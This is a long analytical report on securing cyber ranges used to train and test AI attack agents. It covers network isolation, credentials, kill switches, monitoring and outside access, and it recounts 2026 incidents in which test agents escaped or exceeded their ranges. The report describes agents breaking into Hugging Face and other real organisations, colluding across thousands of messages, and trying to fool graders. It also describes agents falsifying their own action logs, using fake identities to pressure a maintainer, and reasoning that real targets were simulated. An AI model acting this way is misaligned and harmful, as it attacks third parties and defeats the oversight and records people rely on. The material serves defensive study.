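The main argument for connecting a range to the internet is realism. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026) argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and a test without internet access may miss what a model could do for them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in its own tests for the same reason, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

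The argument against internet access is that a connected agent can reach other people's computers. This happened in the summer of 2026 on ranges that testers had deliberately connected and, as OpenAI points out, in tests by Irregular that were supposed to be isolated. Forbidding access does not guarantee isolation either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them.

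Internet access can also spoil the measurement it is supposed to improve. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers on ranges that included commercial training labs and military-grade exercises, and found agents retrieving write-ups, the published solutions to such exercises. An agent that looks up the answer scores well without showing that it could have found the way in itself, and in training it would be rewarded for looking up the answer.

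NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a middle course. Where possible, an agent should be able to reach only the addresses on a strict list, and any traffic it needs should go through a gateway that the operator monitors. This is close to DETERLab's arrangement, with more attention to the permitted traffic. It makes the range somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker can download new tools from anywhere.

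Irregular argues for internet access in tests before a model's release, where missing a capability could mean releasing something dangerous. This argument is weaker for the hospital's contractor, who wants a defender for one network and can put the necessary tools on the range beforehand. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run cyber tests securely, including standards for internet access, but doesn't seem to have published it yet.

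### Shared services and credentials

A range also needs logins, storage and control software, which its operator can share among experiments or provide separately for each one. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using infrastructure for only one run where possible, and letting agents communicate only through intended channels so that they can't coordinate in unauthorised ways.

DETER's experience supports separation. Ostrenga and colleagues reported that the testbed had lost isolation only when someone modified its control software, for example to add a feature. Because all experiments depended on that software, their plan gave each malware experiment its own copies of the control machines behind its own firewall.

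Separation takes more machines and more work. The National Cyber Range kept the cost down by cleaning and reusing hardware, and Hürten and colleagues put each emulated network in its own virtual environment so that several can run at once without interfering. Wiping everything also makes it harder to continue an experiment later, so DETER's plan required a dedicated external drive for each malware project, which the testbed would switch on only behind the firewall.

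AI training limits how far an operator can separate the parts of a cyber range. The contractor's red agent learns from ten copies of the hospital network, so the program that updates the agent's weights has to receive data from all ten. An agent that could reach this shared program from one copy might have a way into the others.

Credentials are a similar problem. A realistic range has to contain some, because finding and using them is often part of the exercise. One of Irregular's scenarios, for example, required the model to identify and use private keys on its way to a database. The contractor can plant invented passwords. The more dangerous credentials are those that work outside the exercise, such as the login for the contractor's storage or a real hospital password that someone copied along with the settings.

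The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. The drawback of short-lived credentials is mostly inconvenience, since a week-long training run needs a way to renew them, and that mechanism needs protection too. Short lifetimes also do little against an agent that misuses a credential within minutes of finding it, so they work best with narrow permissions.

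### Stating the authorised target

An operator can tell the agent what it may attack and configure the network so that the agent can't reach anything else. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both. They want the agent's instructions to set out the task's scope, boundaries and rules of engagement.

Clear instructions take little effort to write and should prevent some accidental breaches, because an agent can't respect a boundary it hasn't been told about. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide some evidence for that warning, listing "scope expansion", in which agents go beyond their assigned task, among the behaviours that emerged in their experiments.

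Irregular had given its agents both the name of an invented company and the internal addresses where they should find it. The name matched a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but it missed this one because the domain was little known. It now recommends repeating the check before every run, because someone may have registered the name since the designers wrote the scenario.

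DETERLab avoided this problem by having researchers enter numerical addresses in a form and turning those addresses into firewall rules. The form was inflexible, though, because researchers who wanted to reach a large public website had to list every address the site used. Such a list suits a known set of machines much better than a test in which the agent has to discover its targets.

### Stopping a run

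Published guidance gives several parties the power to stop a run. Malikussaid and Sutiyo would let a review board halt a whole line of research. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to isolate systems or stop a test, and to try out the emergency procedure before they need it. The AI Security Institute now monitors its tests in real time. NIST, NSA and CISA go furthest towards automation, recommending that organisations decide in advance how to respond to defined situations and build systems that enforce those responses.

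DETER had already planned for automatic stops. Wroclawski and colleagues described tools that would check each experimenter's limits throughout an experiment and respond to a violation with anything from an email to ending the experiment. If the testbed's own limits failed, which was more serious, the software would shut down the testbed.

The main reason to automate is that an agent works much faster than a person can read its log. Irregular found that incidents usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns, when a person might have stopped paying close attention.

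Monitoring a red agent is difficult because its ordinary work looks like an attack. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of what its models legitimately do. Real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A much better monitor might catch every incident and raise a false alarm in only 1 per cent of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs with one incident, it would still raise about 100 false alarms along with the real one.

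A contractor with a week to spare might accept stopping 100 good runs, but this would be harder for a company like Irregular, which typically runs thousands of simulations within two or three days. Operators under such time pressure will be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive. An alarm based on where traffic goes should work better than one based on how hostile it looks, because a legitimate attack on the range has no reason to contact an address outside it. This distinction is much less useful on a range with open internet access.

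### Taking trajectories and checkpoints out

DETER let results out after a scan. The experimenter could ask for particular files, but the testbed's software cleaned and released them, and its staff removed any disks. This procedure would not work for a checkpoint, because no scan of the weights can show that a model is harmless. In DETER's terms, a red checkpoint would resemble unknown malware, for which the plan reserved complete isolation. A scan of a successful trajectory might find no malware, even though the file contains a worked method of attack.

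In their guidance, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to find and restrict the channels through which anyone or anything could copy a model's weights or run the model without monitoring. More detailed rules about people come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) suggest that the developer provide an environment where outside testers can work with a model's weights but can't export anything. Developer and tester would share responsibility for storing transcripts safely and for contracts that require the tester to destroy data.

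Operators still have good reasons to keep some records. NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting and retaining evidence among their ten recommended practices, and nobody can investigate an incident from a wiped range. Malikussaid and Sutiyo's unalterable log would be even more complete. But a complete log of a red agent's work contains its successful trajectories, and nobody can delete an exploit from a log that can't be altered. The published rules on deleting and keeping records are therefore in tension, and an operator who follows both has to decide which records to keep and who may read them. Irregular recommends agreeing before an incident on a framework for sharing transcripts.

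Another reason to let data out is that other research teams can't check a result without it. DARPA plans to release CASTLE's datasets. The case for release is weaker for the contractor's trajectories than for Trident's simulator records, because the trajectories contain real commands against a copy of a working hospital.

### Outside testers

Independent testers may need access to a model before its release, and two recent frameworks try to describe how much. They cover access to models, whereas the DETER rules cover access to a testbed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

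| Level | What the tester can do | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal signals | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Inspect the internals fully and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

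Charnock and colleagues argue that with more access, testers would miss fewer dangerous capabilities and outsiders would have more reason to trust the results. Testers also need enough time, and two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, testers could leak secrets or misuse the model, and supervising them takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage these risks with measures such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and interfaces that let testers analyse some of the model's internals without receiving the weights.

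Hurel and colleagues at RUSI map the risks in more detail. Their matrix, which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support, sets eight kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means that the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. Medium means that the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and low means that it contributes little. These are some of the ratings that matter most for a range:

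| Kind of access | Model theft | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending requests | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Low | High | Not rated |
| The model's tools and environment | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | High |

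The test results from a cyber range can include working exploits, which a thief could use without ever touching the model. Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model carries the greatest risk, and that sending requests and seeing test results carry the least. That may be right for AI models in general, but they call their ratings indicative and open to change with the context. A trained attacker seems a clear case for rating access to test results as riskier.

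The three access levels need similar care because they measure how much of a model's inner workings a tester can see, which is a poor guide to how much harm the tester could do with a red agent. Black-box access can include a version of the model that does not refuse requests. A tester with only black-box access to the hospital's red agent could still have it attack a real network if the agent could get out of the range.

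## How AI agents acted outside their ranges in July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people and companies during security tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in tests built by Irregular had attacked real websites, and an agent in one of AISI's own tests had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. All of these tests measured attack capability with safeguards reduced, and none involved training a defender.

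| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Tests built by Irregular | AISI's cyber range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Measure how well models write exploits | Measure multi-stage attacks before a model's release | Compare a new range with an existing one |
| Intended boundary | No internet access and no contact between agents | No internet access | The simulated networks, with internet access for downloading tools |
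| Safeguards switched off | Misuse filters, along with the standing instructions and action reviews that customers' versions have | Misuse filters | Misuse filters |
| Cause | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared internal service | A wrong setting left the internet connected | Nobody told the agents how they could use the internet |
| Harm | Private code and data copied from Hugging Face; OpenAI's research systems also compromised | Break-ins at several outside organisations; user data copied and records deleted | None found, though agents targeted real people |
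| Time to detection | 11 days after agents reached the internet | About seven months in the slowest case | Three days |
| First response | Stopped the test, rebuilt systems, locked away the research model | Disabled the test, reviewed logs, notified those affected | Stopped all related runs and isolated the machines within about an hour |

The agents broke through a barrier only in OpenAI's test. In Irregular's tests the barrier was missing by mistake, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open. A stronger sandbox might have contained the agents in OpenAI's test, but Irregular mainly needed someone to check the connection before each run. AISI needed to decide what its agents could do online and enforce those limits.

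### Warnings and restarts at OpenAI

OpenAI published its fullest accounts on 26 August, in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test described earlier. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software and was connected to the internet.

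OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about.

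Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The repair had dealt with the known flaws, but the agents still had the same kind of tasks and could reach the same service. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance. It now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

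Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

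Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

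OpenAI detected the break-in itself, but this is not very reassuring because the alert that led to the discovery was triggered by a separate attack on its own systems. Hugging Face might have traced the break-in to OpenAI first, since its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI service in their evidence.

OpenAI also had to find and secure the research model's checkpoints. By 23 July, it reported having shut down all work on that family of models and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the research model and any models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut that down too. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the originals and began changing the encryption keys. The hospital's contractor, with 28 red checkpoints, would benefit from keeping a list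 from the start, since even a leading AI company needed more than a week to find every copy of a model it wanted to stop.

### What the research model had learned in training

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools could not do this. The agent took control of more of the machine than OpenAI had intended, used that control to change the time and was also rewarded.

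This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The reason is clearest in a task that has no legitimate solution. Suppose an agent finds the answer by a forbidden route in 2 per cent of its attempts (an invented figure) and is rewarded only for correct answers. All its reward from this task then follows forbidden behaviour, so training makes that behaviour more likely even though it rarely works.

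ExploitGym contained many tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore more likely to come up than a solved one by a factor of

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI concludes that these tasks did much to lead agents to probe the sandbox and find one another. It also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join in.

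The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198, because the estimate by ExploitGym's creators, mentioned earlier, implies at least 269. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so it may have marked some impossible tasks as solved when a model had cheated.

One of OpenAI's remedies is to reward agents for correctly reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the invented example, a reward of 0.1 for a correct report would be worth five times as much as a 2 per cent chance of a reward of 1. But an agent might also learn to call hard tasks broken. To prevent that, trainers need to know which tasks are broken, and OpenAI apparently did not know this for ExploitGym.

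OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, but its own timeline makes the combination look less rare. On 8 May, during training, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through to the internet. On 12 May, another agent in training left the first message asking for help, because a protein data file was missing. Neither agent went on to attack a company, but ordinary office and science tasks were enough to start the behaviour, without any security work.

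### The METR and Redwood assessment

OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

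OpenAI emphasises that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the right answers within hours, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked. The agents believed the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI agrees that this was part of the explanation, and adds that its grader made no such check.

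Of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent joined quickly, although they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI quotes some agents that refused and left, but in a group this large, a few refusals made little difference because other agents could continue the work.

An agent's own records may be unreliable for reconstructing an incident. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their sample, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. These were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile. It is safer to assume that an agent can alter any record made on a machine it controls, so an operator should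 also log the agent's activity from outside that machine.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI confined the assessment to 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the researchers say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The assessment did not cover training, safeguards or OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the findings about rewarded probing. There was too much material to read by hand, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They acknowledge that because the model was involved in the attack, its analysis might be misleading.

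### A wrong setting in Irregular's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents of similar severity.

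All four incidents happened in tests that Irregular, an outside partner, had built. Irregular says that the publicly disclosed incidents all came from one underlying issue, which it has since fixed, and that a few of its customers were affected. Anthropic told the agents in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left them connected. It also did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

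The consequences varied by model:

| Model | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
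| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task |

In the Opus 4.6 case, as in OpenAI's unsolved tasks, the agent had no acceptable way to stop. A range operator can easily fix this by giving the agent a command that ends the run and checking that the command works.

Irregular also told OpenAI on 29 July that its models had attacked a real website after mistaking it for the fictional target. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, although its audit was continuing. OpenAI says the agents needed neither a sophisticated escape nor an unknown flaw, because the connection was already open.

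The false statement about internet access probably made matters worse, because an agent told it has no internet connection has some reason to treat any system it can reach as part of the exercise. Operators shouldn't tell an agent this unless they have just tested that it is true.

### Permitted internet access at AISI

UK AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain what they could do on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

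Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented a worse result.

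General security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. AISI staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI stopped all related tests before it knew how far the problem went, and lost some test results by doing so. Like AISI, OpenAI had traced strange activity to a cyber test when it responded on 27 June, but it decided to continue, which gave its agents more time.

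AISI's agents had also left material on public websites. One agent offered to collaborate with others on the same task and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login that an agent running another company's model had left in public. Wiping the machines on a range between runs would not have removed this material, so operators who allow internet access also have to clean up outside the range.

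Some instructions were faulty and led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the misbehaviour, but it can't be the whole explanation because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. AISI also concedes that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as newer models became more capable.

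*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought the agents obviously should not have had open internet access, especially after the Hugging Face incident. Others doubted that "rogue" was the right word for agents that hacked when their task was to hack. The first criticism seems fair, since OpenAI had disclosed the incident four days before AISI's test began. The second has some merit for attacks on a lookalike website, but is much less convincing when an agent invents people to deceive a volunteer programmer, which was not part of AISI's task.

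### Whether the agents thought the targets were real

If the agents really believed that everything was a simulation, the main problem was the test set-up. Irregular takes roughly this view, writing that the models believed they were in simulated environments and that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic said something similar in July, when it called its incidents closer to operational failures.

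Anthropic has since changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

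Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but Mythos 5 might have found a reason to ignore one.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

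Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and the UK AISI both found that newer Claude models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether the newer models are better trained or realise that they are being tested.

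Anthropic's replication of its earlier incident doesn't settle that dispute. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible for anyone running a cyber range, because otherwise they would have to rely on the agent to notice a gap in the range's containment.

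### How far the lesson carries over to defensive training

These incidents are relevant mainly to a language model that practises attacks on a range, like the hospital contractor's red agent, which has a command line, a goal and a reason to keep trying. They have little relevance to a blue agent that chooses among fixed moves, or to a red agent in a pure simulator.

The published rates at which agents leave their ranges differ enormously, and the contractor can't rely on either of them. Irregular's rate, mentioned earlier, was below one in 10,000, while AISI's was 8 per cent (ten runs out of 122). If the contractor's range had an open connection, the first rate would imply less than one incident in 5,040 games and the second about 413. The two organisations used different tasks and models, and counted different things. The contractor's games also last only twenty minutes, while the runs in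 Anthropic's incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Training could be riskier than testing because rewarding an agent for cheating makes it more likely to cheat again. Cheating in a test produces a misleading score but doesn't change the model. The contractor's grader should therefore check that the agent won by attacking the copied machines, and the contractor should confirm that every scenario has a solution. If a fault made one of the ten copies of the hospital network impossible to beat, a tenth of the games would teach the red agent only to look for a way to win outside the copied network.

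The contractor needs internet access less than the testers did, but OpenAI's experience shows that switching it off is not enough if the agents share a service that is still connected to the internet.

### The announced repairs

OpenAI is putting high-risk work in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. That seems quick enough for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took hours to spread. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

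OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using knowledge of this incident, and many of these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Anthropic's new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Separate monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

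The companies also say that their normal safeguards would have helped. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic saying that its usual guardrails would have blocked the attacks. But misuse filters would also block the attacks that capability tests need to measure or red agents need to practise. Instructions to stay within bounds don't have this drawback, so there is little reason to leave them out of training.

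AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default. Staff have to justify each use, and AISI is adding finer network controls to go with its real-time monitoring. It also plans to check that each task is solvable as intended. It scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for incidents it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Irregular is expanding its manual reviews and has set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants clearer agreements with customers about each test's set-up. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution, which is close to the conditions its earlier testing missed. METR is to investigate Anthropic's four incidents under an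 initial eight-week agreement, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident dates. This remit is much broader than the one METR had at OpenAI.

### The European Union's AI Act

The incidents also raise questions under the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict the models' sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

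The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That defence looks stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. If the exemption covers both, the Commission could regulate a model once it is on sale but would have little power over the tests and training in which the model is most likely to run without safeguards.

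## Keeping trained models, trajectories and exploits from being copied

Even if a cyber range confines its agents perfectly, someone can still copy the files they leave behind. Anyone with the right password can copy a checkpoint while the red agent is switched off, and nobody notices because the original is still there. Security testers had this problem with their own attack tools long before they trained AI, and their experience gives some idea of the damage a leak can do and what can be done afterwards.

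### Stolen and pirated testing tools

In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a state-sponsored intruder had stolen tools from its red team, the staff who attack customers' systems with permission to find weaknesses. The tools ranged from simple scripts to complete attack frameworks. FireEye (2020) wrote that they contained no zero-day exploits and that many of them were already public. It didn't know whether the thief planned to use the tools or publish them, so it released hundreds of countermeasures with the announcement. Most were detection rules for widely used security programs. FireEye also listed the vulnerabilities organisations needed to fix to make the tools less effective.

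FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen tools, and *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert from the US cyber security agency CISA, mentions no reports of malicious use either. Both accounts date from the first days after the disclosure, so they are weak evidence about what happened later. A better reason to think the damage was limited is that the thief gained few methods that weren't already public.

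An earlier theft, of tools from the US National Security Agency, did much more damage. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) reports that North Korea and Russia used those tools to attack government agencies, hospitals and large companies, at a cost of more than $10 billion. The agency builds its own digital weapons, while FireEye had mostly rebuilt malware it had seen others use. In this respect, the hospital contractor's exploits for old, public flaws resemble FireEye's tools, and its exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities are closer to the agency's.

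Copies of a tool can circulate for years, as happened with Cobalt Strike. It is a commercial program, first developed in 2012, that security staff use to imitate an intruder. Criminals obtained older versions with the licence checks removed. Microsoft reports that attackers used such copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. In 2021, criminals used one of these copies in an attack on Ireland's health service and took over more than 80 per cent of its IT system.

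In 2023 Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group began a joint campaign against the unlicensed copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the campaign as larger and more complex than the company's earlier operations. A US court order let them act against the servers that criminals used to control infected machines. Police forces joined, and by July 2024 they had flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them (86 per cent).

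Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, says that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80 per cent over two years (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). It also says that the average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down fell to less than two weeks worldwide. These are Fortra's own figures and cover only one program, and some of the criminals may have switched to another. Still, the campaign suggests that a leak is partly reversible, even after a decade, if the copies have to contact servers that investigators can find.

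As with these tools, a copy of a trained attack model works as well as the original and runs without the owner's permission. But both remedies work less well against it. FireEye could write detection rules because each of its tools left recognisable traces, whereas a language model can write different commands every time. Investigators could find Cobalt Strike's control servers on the internet, but a thief can run stolen weights on a private computer. The attacks would still cross the internet, but they might contain no sign of which model wrote them.

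The remedies should work much better for the contractor's other files. The contractor could list in advance the vulnerabilities its exploits use, and write detection rules from the commands in its trajectories. If someone stole the files, it could publish the list and the rules within hours, as FireEye did.

### What developers have released on purpose

DARPA and ARPA-H ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built automated systems that find flaws in open-source software, prove that the flaws are real and repair them. To compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems under an open-source licence (DARPA, 2024). Four of the seven finalists released theirs on the day of the results in August 2025. In *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025), DARPA's director said that this put the tools in defenders'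 hands immediately, at a time when attackers were already using AI.

The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems, along with the challenges, the competition's infrastructure and its scoring software. The organisers planted most of the vulnerabilities in the challenges, so inputs that trigger the planted ones should not work on the software people actually use.

The organisers treated real vulnerabilities differently. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition by organisers and participants, reports that the finalists' systems found 25 of these in ten projects. DARPA had counted 18 in August 2025. The organisers report each one privately to the software's maintainers, with the input that triggers it and advice on repair. They withhold the details until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers,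 but details can become public before a fix exists. A hospital that takes six months to update its equipment could be exposed even if the maintainers fix the flaw in a week.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the released systems to generate exploits automatically, use the study's catalogue of techniques to build attack tools faster, or misuse competition data before repairs reach users. They respond that the systems also repair what they find, and that defenders benefit if they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The competition's scoring supports this to some extent, since a patch earned up to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, but a user can still run the search without the repair.

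The stronger argument for this release is that it contained very little trained attack skill. Two teams trained open models further, and only one used its model in the final, to help its patching system find relevant code. Otherwise the teams relied on commercial models, spending about 94 per cent of their language-model budgets with Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who downloads such a system gets a scaffold but still needs a model. If that model is commercial, its provider can refuse requests or close the account.

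How much protection this gives depends on where the skill comes from. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that red-team agents get their attack power from the scaffold rather than the model. That seems too strong, given that Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 on the same exploit tests. But a published scaffold becomes more useful as models improve, and its developers can't withdraw it when a much stronger model appears.

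Cost was another obstacle. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the final, and Zhang and colleagues say the systems use so many resources that small teams would find them hard to adopt. The winning team is now working with the Linux Foundation on OSS-CRS, a project to make such systems practical for everyday use, according to Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*. This is good for maintainers, but it will also make cost less of an obstacle for attackers.

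Other developers have released more of what training produces, including Trident's simulator trajectories and the complete OpenAegis model. Nobody can take back either release, and of the two, only OpenAegis could work directly on real software.

### Attackers' use of published tools

Security researchers have argued for years about whether to publish attack tools. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's adversary simulation work, writes that attackers eventually pick up every such tool, often in cracked or modified versions. He still thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, because defenders need the tools too and capable attackers would work out the methods anyway.

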